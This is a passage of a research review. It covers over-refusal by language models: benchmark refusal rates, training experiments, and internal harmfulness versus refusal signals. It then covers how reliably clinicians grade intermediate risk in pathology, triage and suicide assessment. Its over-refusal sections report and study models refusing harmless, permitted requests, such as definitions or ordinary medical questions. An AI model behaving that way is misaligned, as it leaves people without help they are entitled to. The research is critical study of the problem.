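Imitation gives random answers to contested requests, while reinforcement learning with a weak penalty gives steady answers but a sharp boundary between refusing and complying. If a slight change of wording moves a request from 52% to 48%, the refusal rate in the last column falls from 98% to 2%, but the rate after imitation hardly changes. Kim and Kumar set their penalty at 0.001, which would make the boundary even sharper, although their rewards are on a different scale from those used here.

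Other choices can matter as much as the training method. If the starting policy refuses only 10% of the time, the model with β = 0.1 refuses the 60% request in 45% of runs after training, instead of 88%. If the developer replaces the raters' labels with a majority vote before training, a model trained by imitation also refuses every time, because the data no longer show the raters' disagreement. The randomness of a model's output also depends on its temperature setting. At temperature zero, a model picks the most likely next word at each step, so even a model that had learned to refuse 60% of the time would refuse in nearly every run.

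The calculation treats each request separately and assumes that training reaches the best policy. Real models generalise from one request to another, often based on features that have little to do with harm.

### Refusals triggered by alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill time at an airport, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 40% of the safe prompts that asked for definitions, such as what suicide is. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% of all the safe prompts. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%.

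Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react too strongly to particular words. The pattern of refusals fits this explanation, as does some odd behaviour near the boundary. Without its instructions, Llama 2 would explain how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft but wouldn't help a user beat their partner at checkers. However, the study did not vary the training data, so it could not test the explanation.

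By 2024, the *XSTest* questions had become too easy for some newer models. Cui and colleagues therefore had a language model write toxic prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones, which produced 80,000 test prompts. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusal rates on toxic and safe prompts was 0.89, which suggests that the models differ mainly in their cut-offs. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, however, found almost no such relationship. One possible reason is that Cui and colleagues measured over-refusal on about 1,000 hard prompts, chosen because several leading models had refused them. Differences in cut-off matter most for such prompts.

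*Health-ORSC-Bench* applies a similar method to health, with 31,920 prompts and 30 models. Its hard subset contains only prompts that at least ten of the models refused. The table gives refusal rates on that subset.

| Model | Self-harm prompts | All hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen-Max | 0% | 0.1% |

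The percentages imply that the subset has only 71 self-harm prompts, so each of the middle three figures has a margin of error of about 11 points. The differences between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen-Max are much larger than that. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also tended to refuse dual-use requests, while Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen-Max tended to answer them.

Some of these refusals may be correct. Fifteen models refused a "benign" prompt that asks how to present the colours in skin images so that they support an "illusory" story about a pigmented growth, which could easily be a request to fake medical evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe the prompt as ambiguous, but the benchmark counts every refusal of it as an error. They also detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, a method that can misclassify a reply that declines one part of a request and helps with another.

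Language models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages and counted replies that explicitly declined to answer and gave no useful information. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash never. GPT-4o's refusals were concentrated in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2%). High over-refusal rates on a hard benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how often typical users are refused.

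Newer models don't always refuse less. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmless instructions for a health-care robot. The models refused 11.9% of them on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, both more than other Claude models.

### Experiments that change the training data

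Xue and colleagues tested whether harmless wording in harmful training prompts becomes a trigger for refusal. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help retrieving documents from one legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that had little refusal training left, giving 20% of the weight to refusals and 80% to helpful answers to ordinary instructions.

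The model refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites before this training and 71.4% afterwards. When GPT-4o reworded the rewrites to resemble the training prompts less and less, the refusal rate fell to 70.6%, 64.3% and finally 45.4%. This is good evidence that refusals spread to harmless requests with similar wording. The 45.4% rate for the loosest rewordings suggests that the model had also become much more likely to refuse in general.

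The remedy supports the same explanation. Replacing about 22,000 ordinary instructions in the training data with 248 harmless rewrites, each paired with a helpful answer, reduced refusals on the hard *OR-Bench* prompts from 99.9% to 59.2%, still well above the 16.8% before any refusal training. On one test, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. However, the model trained on ordinary instructions also refused 95.8% of school maths problems, which no commercial chatbot does. The experiment demonstrates a mechanism, but it can't show how much of the over-refusal in commercial models comes from it.

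How the training answers are written matters too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the answers to the harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Answers to harmful requests in training | Safe *XSTest* prompts answered | Harmful requests answered, on two tests |
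|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 4% and 5% |

Because the requests stayed the same, the differences must come from the answers. Stock phrases, such as an apology and a statement of inability, made the model refuse more safe prompts. Kim and Kim argue that the model learns from a fixed phrase to associate refusal with surface features, while a specific reason directs it to what is harmful. The effect of the phrases is well supported for these small models, and the benefit of naming the action fits the argument. The reason for the effect is less certain, because answers that explain a danger differ from stock refusals in many ways, including length.

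Lack of context also contributes to over-refusal, at least for spoken requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that accept audio and found that average over-refusal fell for every model when a written description of the background came with the recording. Instructing the models to be safe always produced the highest refusal rates, which reached 100% in some cases.

Kim and Kumar propose another explanation, that a model's written reasoning often acts as a "rubber stamp" for a decision it was going to make anyway. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the reasoning seldom explored harmful content. When it did, the final answer tended to be more harmful. The explanation is plausible, but this test doesn't establish it. The prompts were plainly harmful, so the results are weak evidence about borderline requests. A model could also weigh a harmless reading against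 a harmful one without writing anything that a moderation classifier would flag.

### Refusals that change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model changes its decision on the same request. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each received 876 harmful requests. Each model received each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and Claude 3.5 Haiku classified the replies as refusing, partly answering or complying.

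Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of response. The share rose with temperature, from 5–12% at zero to 13–24% at the highest setting. Many of the changes involved partial answers. The average share across models was 24.9% when compliance, partial answers and refusals were counted separately, 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

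Some of the apparent changes in responses came from the judge's inconsistent labeling. At a temperature of zero, Qwen 2.5 gave word-for-word identical replies in all five runs for 154 requests, yet the judge, Haiku, gave mixed labels for nine of them. For the two models that a second judge also assessed, the share of requests with changing responses fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen used only replies on which the judges agreed. That filter may also remove some real changes, so neither number can be taken as the true share.

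Larsen suggests that models' responses vary most when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text fit this idea. For 89% of them, no single kind of response appeared in at least 16 of the 20 runs. None of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable. But Larsen sorted the requests into topics by keyword, and no one rated how ambiguous each request was. The self-harm requests also came from collections of plainly harmful prompts, so their stability doesn't show that models respond consistently to intermediate-risk requests.

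Larsen also found that a model's responses were less stable on requests it complied with more often. That correlation is partly built in, because when a model refuses most requests nearly every time, any compliance makes its responses less stable.

The consistency of newer models on individual RAND questions favours the sharp boundary predicted by the reinforcement learning calculation over the prediction of the imitation calculation. Gondil's finding that rewording sometimes changed a model's decision also fits a sharp boundary, since small changes could move a request across it. Neither result identifies the training method as the cause, because developers don't publish the labels and penalties they used for these models. A more direct test would run models many times on requests with known levels of disagreement among raters, such as those from the study by Li and colleagues. If imitation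 of divided labels were the main cause, refusal rates would track the share of raters who call a request harmful, whereas a sharp boundary would produce a sudden jump in refusals.

### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

A model may also refuse a request even though its internal activations indicate that the request is harmless. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the end of the user's message with those at the end of the formatting markers between the message and the reply. They identified the typical activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered, then checked which group the model's mistakes resembled.

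Zhao and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of harmless requests it wrongly refused resembled those of other harmless requests at the end of the user's message, but resembled those of other refused requests at the end of the formatting markers. They conclude that the model first represents whether a request is harmful and then, separately, whether to refuse it. If so, some over-refusal occurs even though the model has correctly represented the request as harmless, and better recognition of harm would not fix it.

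Researchers can subtract the average activations for one group of requests from those for another to get a direction, then add that direction to a model's activations to see what changes. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues then asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

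This test shows that the two directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the model still represented the request as harmless after the refusal direction was added, because that direction also makes negative words more likely. In the conference slides for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, adding it changed the answer to "No" even for a plainly harmful request. When a reader raised a related concern in an online discussion of the paper, the researchers replied that the direction may trigger refusal words rather than a decision to decline. The comparison of activations is therefore the better evidence that models refuse requests they represent as harmless.

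*HARC* (2026) reports the same basic separation in other models, across five families. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether refusal draws on the same information as moral judgement. In the open model OLMo-3, the directions for refusing and for judging something wrong had a cosine similarity of 0.10. Swapping parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests suggested that refusal responded mainly to a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgement used much broader information. Refusal is thus separate from the harm signal but still depends on it. In Llama, however, the same kind of test showed that refusal drew on broader moral content.

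Other work seems to conflict with the idea that models represent wrongly refused requests as harmless. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that, in two models, the hard *OR-Bench* prompts had activations closer to those of harmful prompts than the easier ones did. Xue and colleagues likewise found that the harmless requests a model refused had activations closer to those of its refusal triggers. But they measured this at the final position in the prompt. If that position comes after the formatting markers, the similarity may reflect only that the model refuses both kinds of request, not that it represents both as harmful.

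These studies mostly compare harmful requests with harmless ones, so they don't show whether the harmfulness signal rises steadily across intermediate levels of risk. If it does, developers could use it to choose graded responses, including the partial answers that safe-completion training aims for. If it instead jumps from low to high, as the answers about tool use did in Dong and colleagues' experiment, a model would have little basis for distinguishing passive thoughts of death from active planning. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between kinds of risk than the refusal direction does. A signal learned from criminal requests may therefore work poorly for self-harm, even though the same general refusal mechanism can act on disclosures of distress.

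## Agreement studies: how clinicians rate middle cases

Language models have trouble telling the middle levels of a risk scale apart, but people may find those levels just as hard. Researchers test this by giving many clinicians the same cases. A panel of experts usually settles on a reference answer for each case, and the researchers report how often the other clinicians matched it at each level. An average over all cases can hide low agreement in the middle if agreement on clear cases is high. In some studies, clinicians also judge the same cases again months later to show how often they change their answers.

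Some of the largest studies come from pathology, where doctors diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope. The doctors in a study all see the same slides, so differences in their diagnoses must come from the doctors, not from a patient telling them different things.

### Breast biopsies

In *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, Elmore, Longton and Carney (2015) had 115 American pathologists each diagnose 60 biopsies from a set of 240. The four possible diagnoses, from least to most serious, were benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Three specialists diagnosed every biopsy separately, then met to agree on a reference diagnosis. The last column of the table shows how often the specialists' initial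 diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis.

| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Chose a milder diagnosis | Chose a more serious one | Specialists' first diagnosis agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | – | 13% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – | 97% |

Cases in a middle category can be rated too high or too low, so we would expect some extra error. Pathologists overrated 13% of benign cases and underrated 4% of invasive cancers, which suggests an error rate of roughly 17% for a category open to both kinds of error. The rate for DCIS was close to this, at 16%, but the rate for atypia was 52%. Being in the middle therefore doesn't by itself make a category unreliable. The main difficulty is the boundary between benign tissue and atypia, which pathologists seem to draw in different places.

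The reference diagnosis was also least certain for atypia. The specialists' own first diagnoses matched it only 80% of the time, even though they all helped decide it. This accounts for some of the low agreement, but the other pathologists still matched it 32 percentage points less often than the specialists did. There is also no evidence that the specialists' diagnoses better predict what happens to patients.

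Pathologists probably make fewer errors in everyday practice than they did in the study. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases, compared with 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice, and the researchers chose difficult specimens. The pathologists also saw only one slide per case and couldn't consult a colleague.

### Skin lesions and repeated readings

*Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar study of moles and melanomas, with 187 pathologists and 240 biopsies. The study grouped diagnoses into five classes, each with its own suggested treatment, from nothing further for class I to wide surgery and possibly a lymph node biopsy for class V. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists judged the same slides again without knowing they were the same.

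| Class | Example | Matched the expert panel | Same pathologist chose the class again | Another pathologist chose the same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary mole | 92% | 77% | 71% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| III | Melanoma in situ | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| IV | Early invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% | 46% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% | 77% |

The pathologists matched the panel less often on all three middle classes than on the classes at either end, and the gap was larger than the middle classes' extra boundary would explain. A model that matched the panel on half of the class II cases would match it twice as often as these pathologists did.

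The repeated readings help separate noise from real differences of opinion, which the studies of people rating chatbot requests could not do. When a pathologist put a case in class II, another pathologist chose a different class 75% of the time, but the same pathologist also chose a different class 65% of the time when rereading it. Most of the disagreement about class II would therefore remain even if every pathologist had the same standards. Pathologists used class II less often than the other classes, which makes a match less likely, but this doesn't explain the result. After correcting for chance, so that 0% is chance agreement and 100% is perfect agreement, pathologists' agreement with themselves was 27% for class II, 67% for class I and 78% for class V.

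Most of the errors ran in one direction, so noise doesn't fully explain them. Of the 4,301 readings that differed from the panel's, 87% were milder. Pathologists underrated 54% of cases in class III, the central class, and overrated only 6%. Random error would have moved those cases up about as often as down. The pathologists evidently needed more evidence than the panel did before calling a lesion serious.

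That habit may be sensible in ordinary work. Elmore and colleagues cite figures from a large health plan in which 83% of these biopsies were class I and 15% belonged to the three middle classes. A doctor used to that mix has good reason to lean towards "benign" when unsure, but doing so lowers accuracy in a test where only 10% of cases are class I.

The rarity of middle cases also makes overall accuracy look good. Elmore and colleagues estimate that, in ordinary practice, an expert panel would confirm 83% of all diagnoses, but only 26% of those in class II, 35% in class III and 51% in class IV.

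No laboratory test settles which diagnosis is right, so the researchers tried two other reference standards: the most common answer among pathologists with specialist skin training, and the most common among all participants. Disagreement in the three middle classes stayed above 40% with each. The pathologists also varied in their vocabulary, using an average of ten different terms for each slide. For one slide, 36 pathologists gave 18 different names. Many of those names lead to the same treatment, so sorting them into five classes removes some disagreements that are only about words. Agreement in the table is low even after that sorting.

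### Thyroid samples and emergency triage

Thyroid samples show that adding grades to an uncertain category can increase disagreement. Doctors take cells from a lump with a fine needle, and a pathologist reports how likely cancer is. *Subclassification of Follicular Neoplasms Recommended by the Japan Thyroid Association* describes guidelines that divide one group of indeterminate samples into "favor benign", "borderline" and "favor malignant". In that paper's test, four reviewers graded 20 lesions and all chose the same grade for only six. They never differed by more than one grade, so they broadly agreed on how worrying each lesion was but not on the boundaries between grades.

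Słowińska-Klencka, Klencki and colleagues (2021), in *Low reproducibility of equivocal categories of the Bethesda System*, also found poor agreement when five experienced specialists reread samples from 213 lumps. All the samples came from the three equivocal categories of a widely used reporting system. The study had no clearly benign or malignant samples for comparison, so it can't show that agreement is worse in the middle. Agreement scores also tend to be lower when all the cases are similar.

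Even the diagnosis after surgery can change with the definition of cancer. In *Outcome and diagnostic reproducibility of the thyroid cytology “indeterminate categories” SIAPEC/SIE 2014*, 17% of lumps in the lower of two indeterminate grades and 40% in the higher one proved malignant after surgery. Those rates fell to 6% and 28% when the researchers applied the World Health Organization's 2017 definitions, which no longer counted some of the same tumours as cancer.

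Emergency nurses must sort patients much faster. Over 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level I (most urgent) to level V. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 California hospitals in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*. They checked each patient's triage level against the care that followed, rather than comparing nurses with one another. A level III patient counted as under-triaged if they later needed critical treatment, and as over-triaged if they needed fewer than two kinds of test or treatment.

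Nurses put 61% of patients at level III, the middle level. They assigned too much urgency in 29% of all visits and too little in 3%. The largest group of under-triaged patients were emergencies placed at level III instead of level II. But level III had so many patients that it could produce the most errors even with an ordinary error rate, so we can't conclude from these results that nurses choose it when in doubt.

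Later care is also an imperfect standard. A nurse can't know which tests a doctor will order, and Sax and colleagues suggest that a patient's triage level may itself influence how many tests the doctor orders. Earlier estimates of the share of patients triaged wrongly range from 12% to 45%, partly because the studies defined errors differently.

### Suicide risk

For suicide risk, the closest equivalent to the pathology studies is *Reliability of Suicide Risk Estimates* (2024). The researchers asked 256 psychotherapists and psychology students to rate 24 written cases of low, moderate, severe or extreme risk, and to rate them again two weeks later. The raters had no scale or checklist. Measured with AC1, a coefficient similar to kappa, agreement among psychotherapists was 0.44, and agreement with their own earlier ratings was 0.59. For students, the figures were 0.35 and 0.47. Agreement was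 highest for low and extreme risk.

The pathologists who judged skin lesions had similar kappas, 0.42 with one another and 0.57 with their own earlier judgments. The studies used different coefficients, so the comparison is rough, but written cases of suicide risk don't seem unusually hard to grade. The psychiatrists who checked Krishnan and colleagues' labels agreed much more closely, but on only 20 posts and by a measure that gives partial credit for near misses.

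Clinicians can also disagree about what to do even when they agree about the danger. *Suicide Risk Assessment in Australian Emergency Departments* (Weiland, Cotter and colleagues, 2014) described five patients to emergency doctors and nurses, who could choose to admit each patient, discharge them with a community team visit within 24 hours, or discharge them with a family doctor's appointment within a week. Only 7.7% of those invited took part.

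In the clearly high-risk case, 92% of clinicians chose the same option. In the most divisive case, which mixed risk factors with protective ones, 59% did. Two clinicians picked at random would agree at least 85% of the time on the high-risk patient, but about half the time on the patient with mixed factors. Weiland and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have been unsure how much support the second patient would get at home, an uncertainty about local services as much as about the patient's state of mind. Clinicians also disagreed about the clearly low-risk patient, but 97% would have sent that patient home and differed only about the follow-up.

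Berman, Stark and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Patient and Therapist Factors on Suicide Risk Assessment*, likewise found that 333 clinicians' risk ratings did not always match their decisions about hospitalization. Some of the variation in ratings had little to do with the patient, since clinicians' religiosity and relationship status predicted how much risk they saw.

Official guidance can also leave the choice of care open after a patient's risk has been rated. Clinicians at the US Veterans Health Administration use a table to rate short-term (acute) and long-term (chronic) suicide risk separately as low, intermediate or high. According to *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* (Lauderdale, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025), a person at intermediate acute risk may need a psychiatric ward or intensive outpatient care, depending on their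 intent, symptoms and reasons for living. Two clinicians who agree on an "intermediate" rating can therefore choose very different care.

Lauderdale and colleagues also summarise an earlier study in which 42 clinicians from the Cohen Veterans Network used the table to rate fictional veterans. Their ratings mostly matched those of the experts who had prepared the cases, but the clinicians understood terms such as suicidal intent differently. The network reported in 2023 that grading suicide risk still depends heavily on subjective judgement, even after validated screening.

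That study is little help with the middle band. Of the four cases that Lauderdale and colleagues reused to test language models, three had high acute risk, one had intermediate risk and none had low risk. The least acute case, which the models overrated, was therefore the intermediate one, so the errors that an earlier section described as falling at the extremes aren't evidence that the models overrate people at low risk.

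#### Is "moderate" a safe default?

Weiland and colleagues found that clinicians responded cautiously to mixed cases, rating all three as high risk and most often choosing admission for each. Unsure clinicians might also be cautious by choosing "moderate" because it seems easiest to defend later, but there is little direct evidence of this.

*Assessment of Rates of Suicide Risk Screening* reports that clinicians rated 34% of American veterans evaluated in emergency or urgent care as high acute risk and 24% as low, which leaves about 42% in between. In ambulatory care they rated 9% as high and 50% as low, which leaves 41%. The middle share was nearly the same in both settings, although the high-risk share was about four times as large in emergency care. Clinicians may have been defaulting to the middle rating in both settings. But the middle share could also stay the same if emergency patients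 were at higher risk overall, because patients shifting from low to intermediate could replace those shifting from intermediate to high. Researchers would need to give many clinicians the same cases to tell these explanations apart.

### What improves agreement

Second readings help most when clinicians can tell which cases need them, and pathologists can do this to some extent. In the breast study, they matched the reference in 82% of readings when they didn't want a second opinion and 63% when they did. They wanted one for 36% of readings, which contained 53% of the disagreements with the reference. Referring only those cases would use colleagues' time well but miss almost half of the disagreements. This policy might work less well for suicide risk, because the Australian emergency clinicians reported high confidence in every case, including the one they disagreed on most.

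*Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* describes 121 skin lesions that two experts re-examined at a specialist melanoma unit. Their diagnosis differed from the original in 56% of cases and was radically different in 25%. They diagnosed melanoma in five lesions that had first been read as benign. The experts also had clinical findings and sometimes magnified images of the skin, so this extra information may have mattered as much as their experience.

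Clearer definitions may improve agreement, but the comparisons are weak. *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions* cites a study in which 16 experts diagnosed 48 skin lesions. After researchers converted the diagnoses into the five treatment-based classes, the average weighted kappa was 0.70 to 0.72. This is well above the 0.42 among ordinary pathologists, but the readers in this study were experts and the weighting gave credit for near misses.

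In *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth*, a study from a related field, staff used a structured checklist and agreed very closely on whether young people had a low, moderate or high risk of violence, though they agreed poorly on some of the checklist's items. Overall agreement can be high mainly because staff separate low from high risk well, so this result doesn't establish that they agreed on who was at moderate risk.

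Another approach is to merge levels that lead to the same action. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* groups "no risk" with "low" as a decision not to intervene, and "moderate" with "high" as a decision to intervene. If four raters choose "moderate" and one chooses "high", they agree 80% on the level but 100% on the action. Merging doesn't help with a person on the border between "low" and "moderate", because raters who disagree about the level also disagree about whether to intervene.

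Clinicians can also sort people by the kind of problem they have. In *Identifying subtypes of suicidality*, raters assigned 75 emergency patients to four types, including suicidality linked to depressive thinking and suicidality linked to turmoil in a person's life. Reliability ranged from 0.83 to 0.96, but high reliability doesn't show that patients sorted this way do better. The types aren't ranked, so there is no middle category, and they may be a better guide to what a person needs than a rating of "moderate". Sorting the medium-risk RAND questions by type could also help, since they include both requests for advice and questions about methods.

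One more fact about the patient would sometimes help clinicians rate a middle case. Sax and colleagues identified 24,181 level III visits as under-triaged because the patient later needed a particular kind of urgent medication. In half of these visits, the medication was concentrated glucose, and more than half of the patients who received it were taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. Sax and colleagues propose alerting triage nurses to such prescriptions but did not test the idea.

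*Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment* (Torino, Delvecchio and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned Italian trial that will directly test training and a structured scale for suicide risk. The researchers aim to recruit at least 500 people, from psychiatrists to members of the public, and expect every group to agree least on intermediate cases. Half the participants will receive about five minutes of training and use the Columbia scale to choose low, moderate or high risk. The others will use their own judgement to rate risk from 1 to 9, and their ratings will be converted into three bands. Because the two halves will differ in training, tool and answer format, the trial won't be able to show which of these caused any difference in agreement.

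## Follow-up studies of suicide risk bands

Clinicians can agree about a patient's suicide risk and still be wrong about what will happen. Follow-up studies test risk ratings by measuring what share of patients in each band harmed themselves again or died over the following months or years. If the ratings predict well, those rates should rise clearly with each higher band, and most of the deaths should come from the high band.

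### Four scales and 18 suicides

Steeg, Quinlivan and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide*, tested four scales on 4,000 visits to English emergency departments after self-harm. About 3,150 people made these visits between 2010 and 2012. After 28% of the visits, the patient returned within six months because they had self-harmed again. Death records were available for 3,962 visits, and 18 of these were followed by a suicide within six months.

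Two of the scales, the Manchester Self-Harm Rule and the ReACT Self-Harm Rule, have four yes-or-no items each, such as a history of self-harm or current psychiatric treatment. A yes to any item puts the patient in the higher of two bands. The SAD PERSONS Scale and a modified version of it have ten items each and sort patients into low, moderate and high risk. The table shows how many of the 18 suicides each cut-off would have caught. The last column gives the number expected from flagging the same share of visits at random.

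| Who gets flagged | Visits flagged | Suicides caught | Suicides missed | Caught by random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester rule, any yes | 89% | 16 | 2 | 15.9 |
| ReACT rule, any yes | 82% | 14 | 4 | 14.7 |
| SAD PERSONS, moderate or high | 30% | 6 | 12 | 5.4 |
| SAD PERSONS, high only | 7% | 2 | 16 | 1.3 |
| Modified SAD PERSONS, moderate or high | 10% | 3 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Modified SAD PERSONS, high only | 1% | 0 | 18 | 0.2 |

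The Manchester rule missed only two suicides because it flagged nearly everyone. It flags anyone with a history of self-harm, and people with such a history made 69% of the visits. A hospital that wanted fewer flags could use the SAD PERSONS Scale and act on moderate and high ratings, but 12 of the 18 suicides came after a low rating. If it acted only on high ratings, it would miss 16. None of the cut-offs did much better than chance, so a cut-off that misses fewer deaths does so mostly by raising more false alarms.

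Eighteen suicides are too few to prove that the scales are useless. The odds of suicide were 1.03 times as high in the Manchester rule's higher band as in its lower one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 4.5. The rule could therefore be moderately helpful, or it could mislead clinicians by putting people at greater risk in the lower band.

Repeat self-harm is much more common than suicide, so the results for it are firmer. Patients returned after 5% of the visits that the Manchester rule rated low and after 31% of the others. A low rating, which requires a no to all four items, is therefore quite informative, but only 11% of visits received one. The rule had an area under the curve of 0.71, while a single cut-off with its sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 15% would give only 0.57. Presumably the number of yes answers carries information that sorting everyone into two bands discards.

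The SAD PERSONS scales did no better than chance, with areas under the curve of 0.51 and 0.49. These results may slightly understate the scales' accuracy, because the researchers had to work out the scores from hospital records. Only 2% of visits had information on all ten items, and the researchers estimated the missing ones statistically.

Taylor, Steeg and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items*, avoided most of this problem by using a study in which staff completed the scales when they saw the patients. Across 483 episodes of self-harm, the two SAD PERSONS scales had areas under the curve of 0.55 and 0.58 for predicting another episode within six months. A new scale made from the best items did no better, at 0.56. Clinicians' ratings of the likelihood of repetition, from 1 to 10, reached 0.74, and patients' ratings of their own likelihood reached 0.71.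 The study was too small to test predictions of suicide, but it suggests that asking patients how likely they are to self-harm again can be more useful than adding up risk factors.

### Larger collections of studies

*Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) combined 53 samples with 3,114 suicides among about 315,000 people. The odds of suicide were 4.84 times as high in the high-risk groups as among other patients. But over an average of about five years, only 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the rest. The high-risk groups contained 56% of the suicides, so nearly half the people who died had received a lower rating.

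Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients will die by suicide. With the pooled sensitivity of 56% and specificity of 79%, clinicians would put about 217 patients in the high-risk group, and 11 of them would die by suicide. The other nine deaths would be among the 783 patients rated lower risk. Patients in the high-risk group are more likely to die by suicide, but a service that helped only them would direct most of its effort to people who would not, and would miss almost half of those who would.

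The odds ratio of 4.84 is probably too high. Studies with strong results seem to have been more likely to be published, and correcting for this reduced the ratio to 3.18. Large and colleagues also used the cut-off with the highest suicide rate in the high-risk group when a study reported several. Odds ratios in individual studies ranged from 1.02 to 37, so the average is a poor guide to how well any one scale would work in a new hospital. Recent studies did no better than older ones.

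The figures could also understate how well clinicians recognised danger. If better care saved some of the patients rated high-risk, their ratings would look like false alarms. Large and colleagues could not estimate the size of this effect.

Researchers have tried to improve prediction with machine learning, in which an algorithm searches health records for combinations of factors that predict suicide. Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, compared 102 models and sets of clinical judgements. The pooled odds ratio was 11.6 for machine learning (confidence interval 6.0 to 22.3) and 4.7 for clinical judgement (2.1 to 10.9), but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all methods, 2.8% of people rated high-risk in the cohort studies died by suicide.

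*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent review of these algorithms, covering 53 studies and 35 million records. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, depending on outcome and study type, and specificity from 91% to 95%. Between 6% and 17% of the people flagged went on to have the predicted outcome. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than traditional scales and not accurate enough for deciding who gets treatment.

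The comparison with traditional scales seems too harsh on these algorithms, which were 6.5 to 9.9 times as likely to flag someone who later had the outcome as someone who didn't. The sensitivity and specificity that Large and colleagues found give a ratio of only 2.7. But the populations differed, and most of the machine learning studies had a high or unclear risk of bias, so the true advantage could be much smaller.

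The conclusion about treatment is better supported, at least for suicide. Spittal and colleagues calculated how often a flag would be correct if it were ten times as likely in people who later had the outcome as in those who didn't. In the general population, 0.1% of those flagged would die by suicide within a year, compared with 17% among people leaving hospital after self-harm. In the hospital group, 66% of flags for repeat self-harm would be correct, which could be accurate enough for some decisions. But these figures assume that an algorithm would work equally well in every group, and Corke and colleagues found that models did worse among people who had already self-harmed or attempted suicide.

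### Clinicians' ratings and a statistical model

Most of these reviews barely cover the ordinary ratings that clinicians write in patients' notes. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes a study in *JAMA Psychiatry* by Bentley, Kennedy and colleagues that fills some of this gap. In the study, 2,577 clinicians at 12 American hospitals assessed 89,957 patients. They asked about suicidal thoughts, plans, behaviour and intent, then rated each patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers then searched the patients' records for emergency visits for a suicide attempt, and built a statistical model from the 87 items clinicians had filled in during the assessment.

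| Setting of the assessment | Attempted suicide within 90 days | Area under the curve, clinicians' rating | Area under the curve, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinic | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
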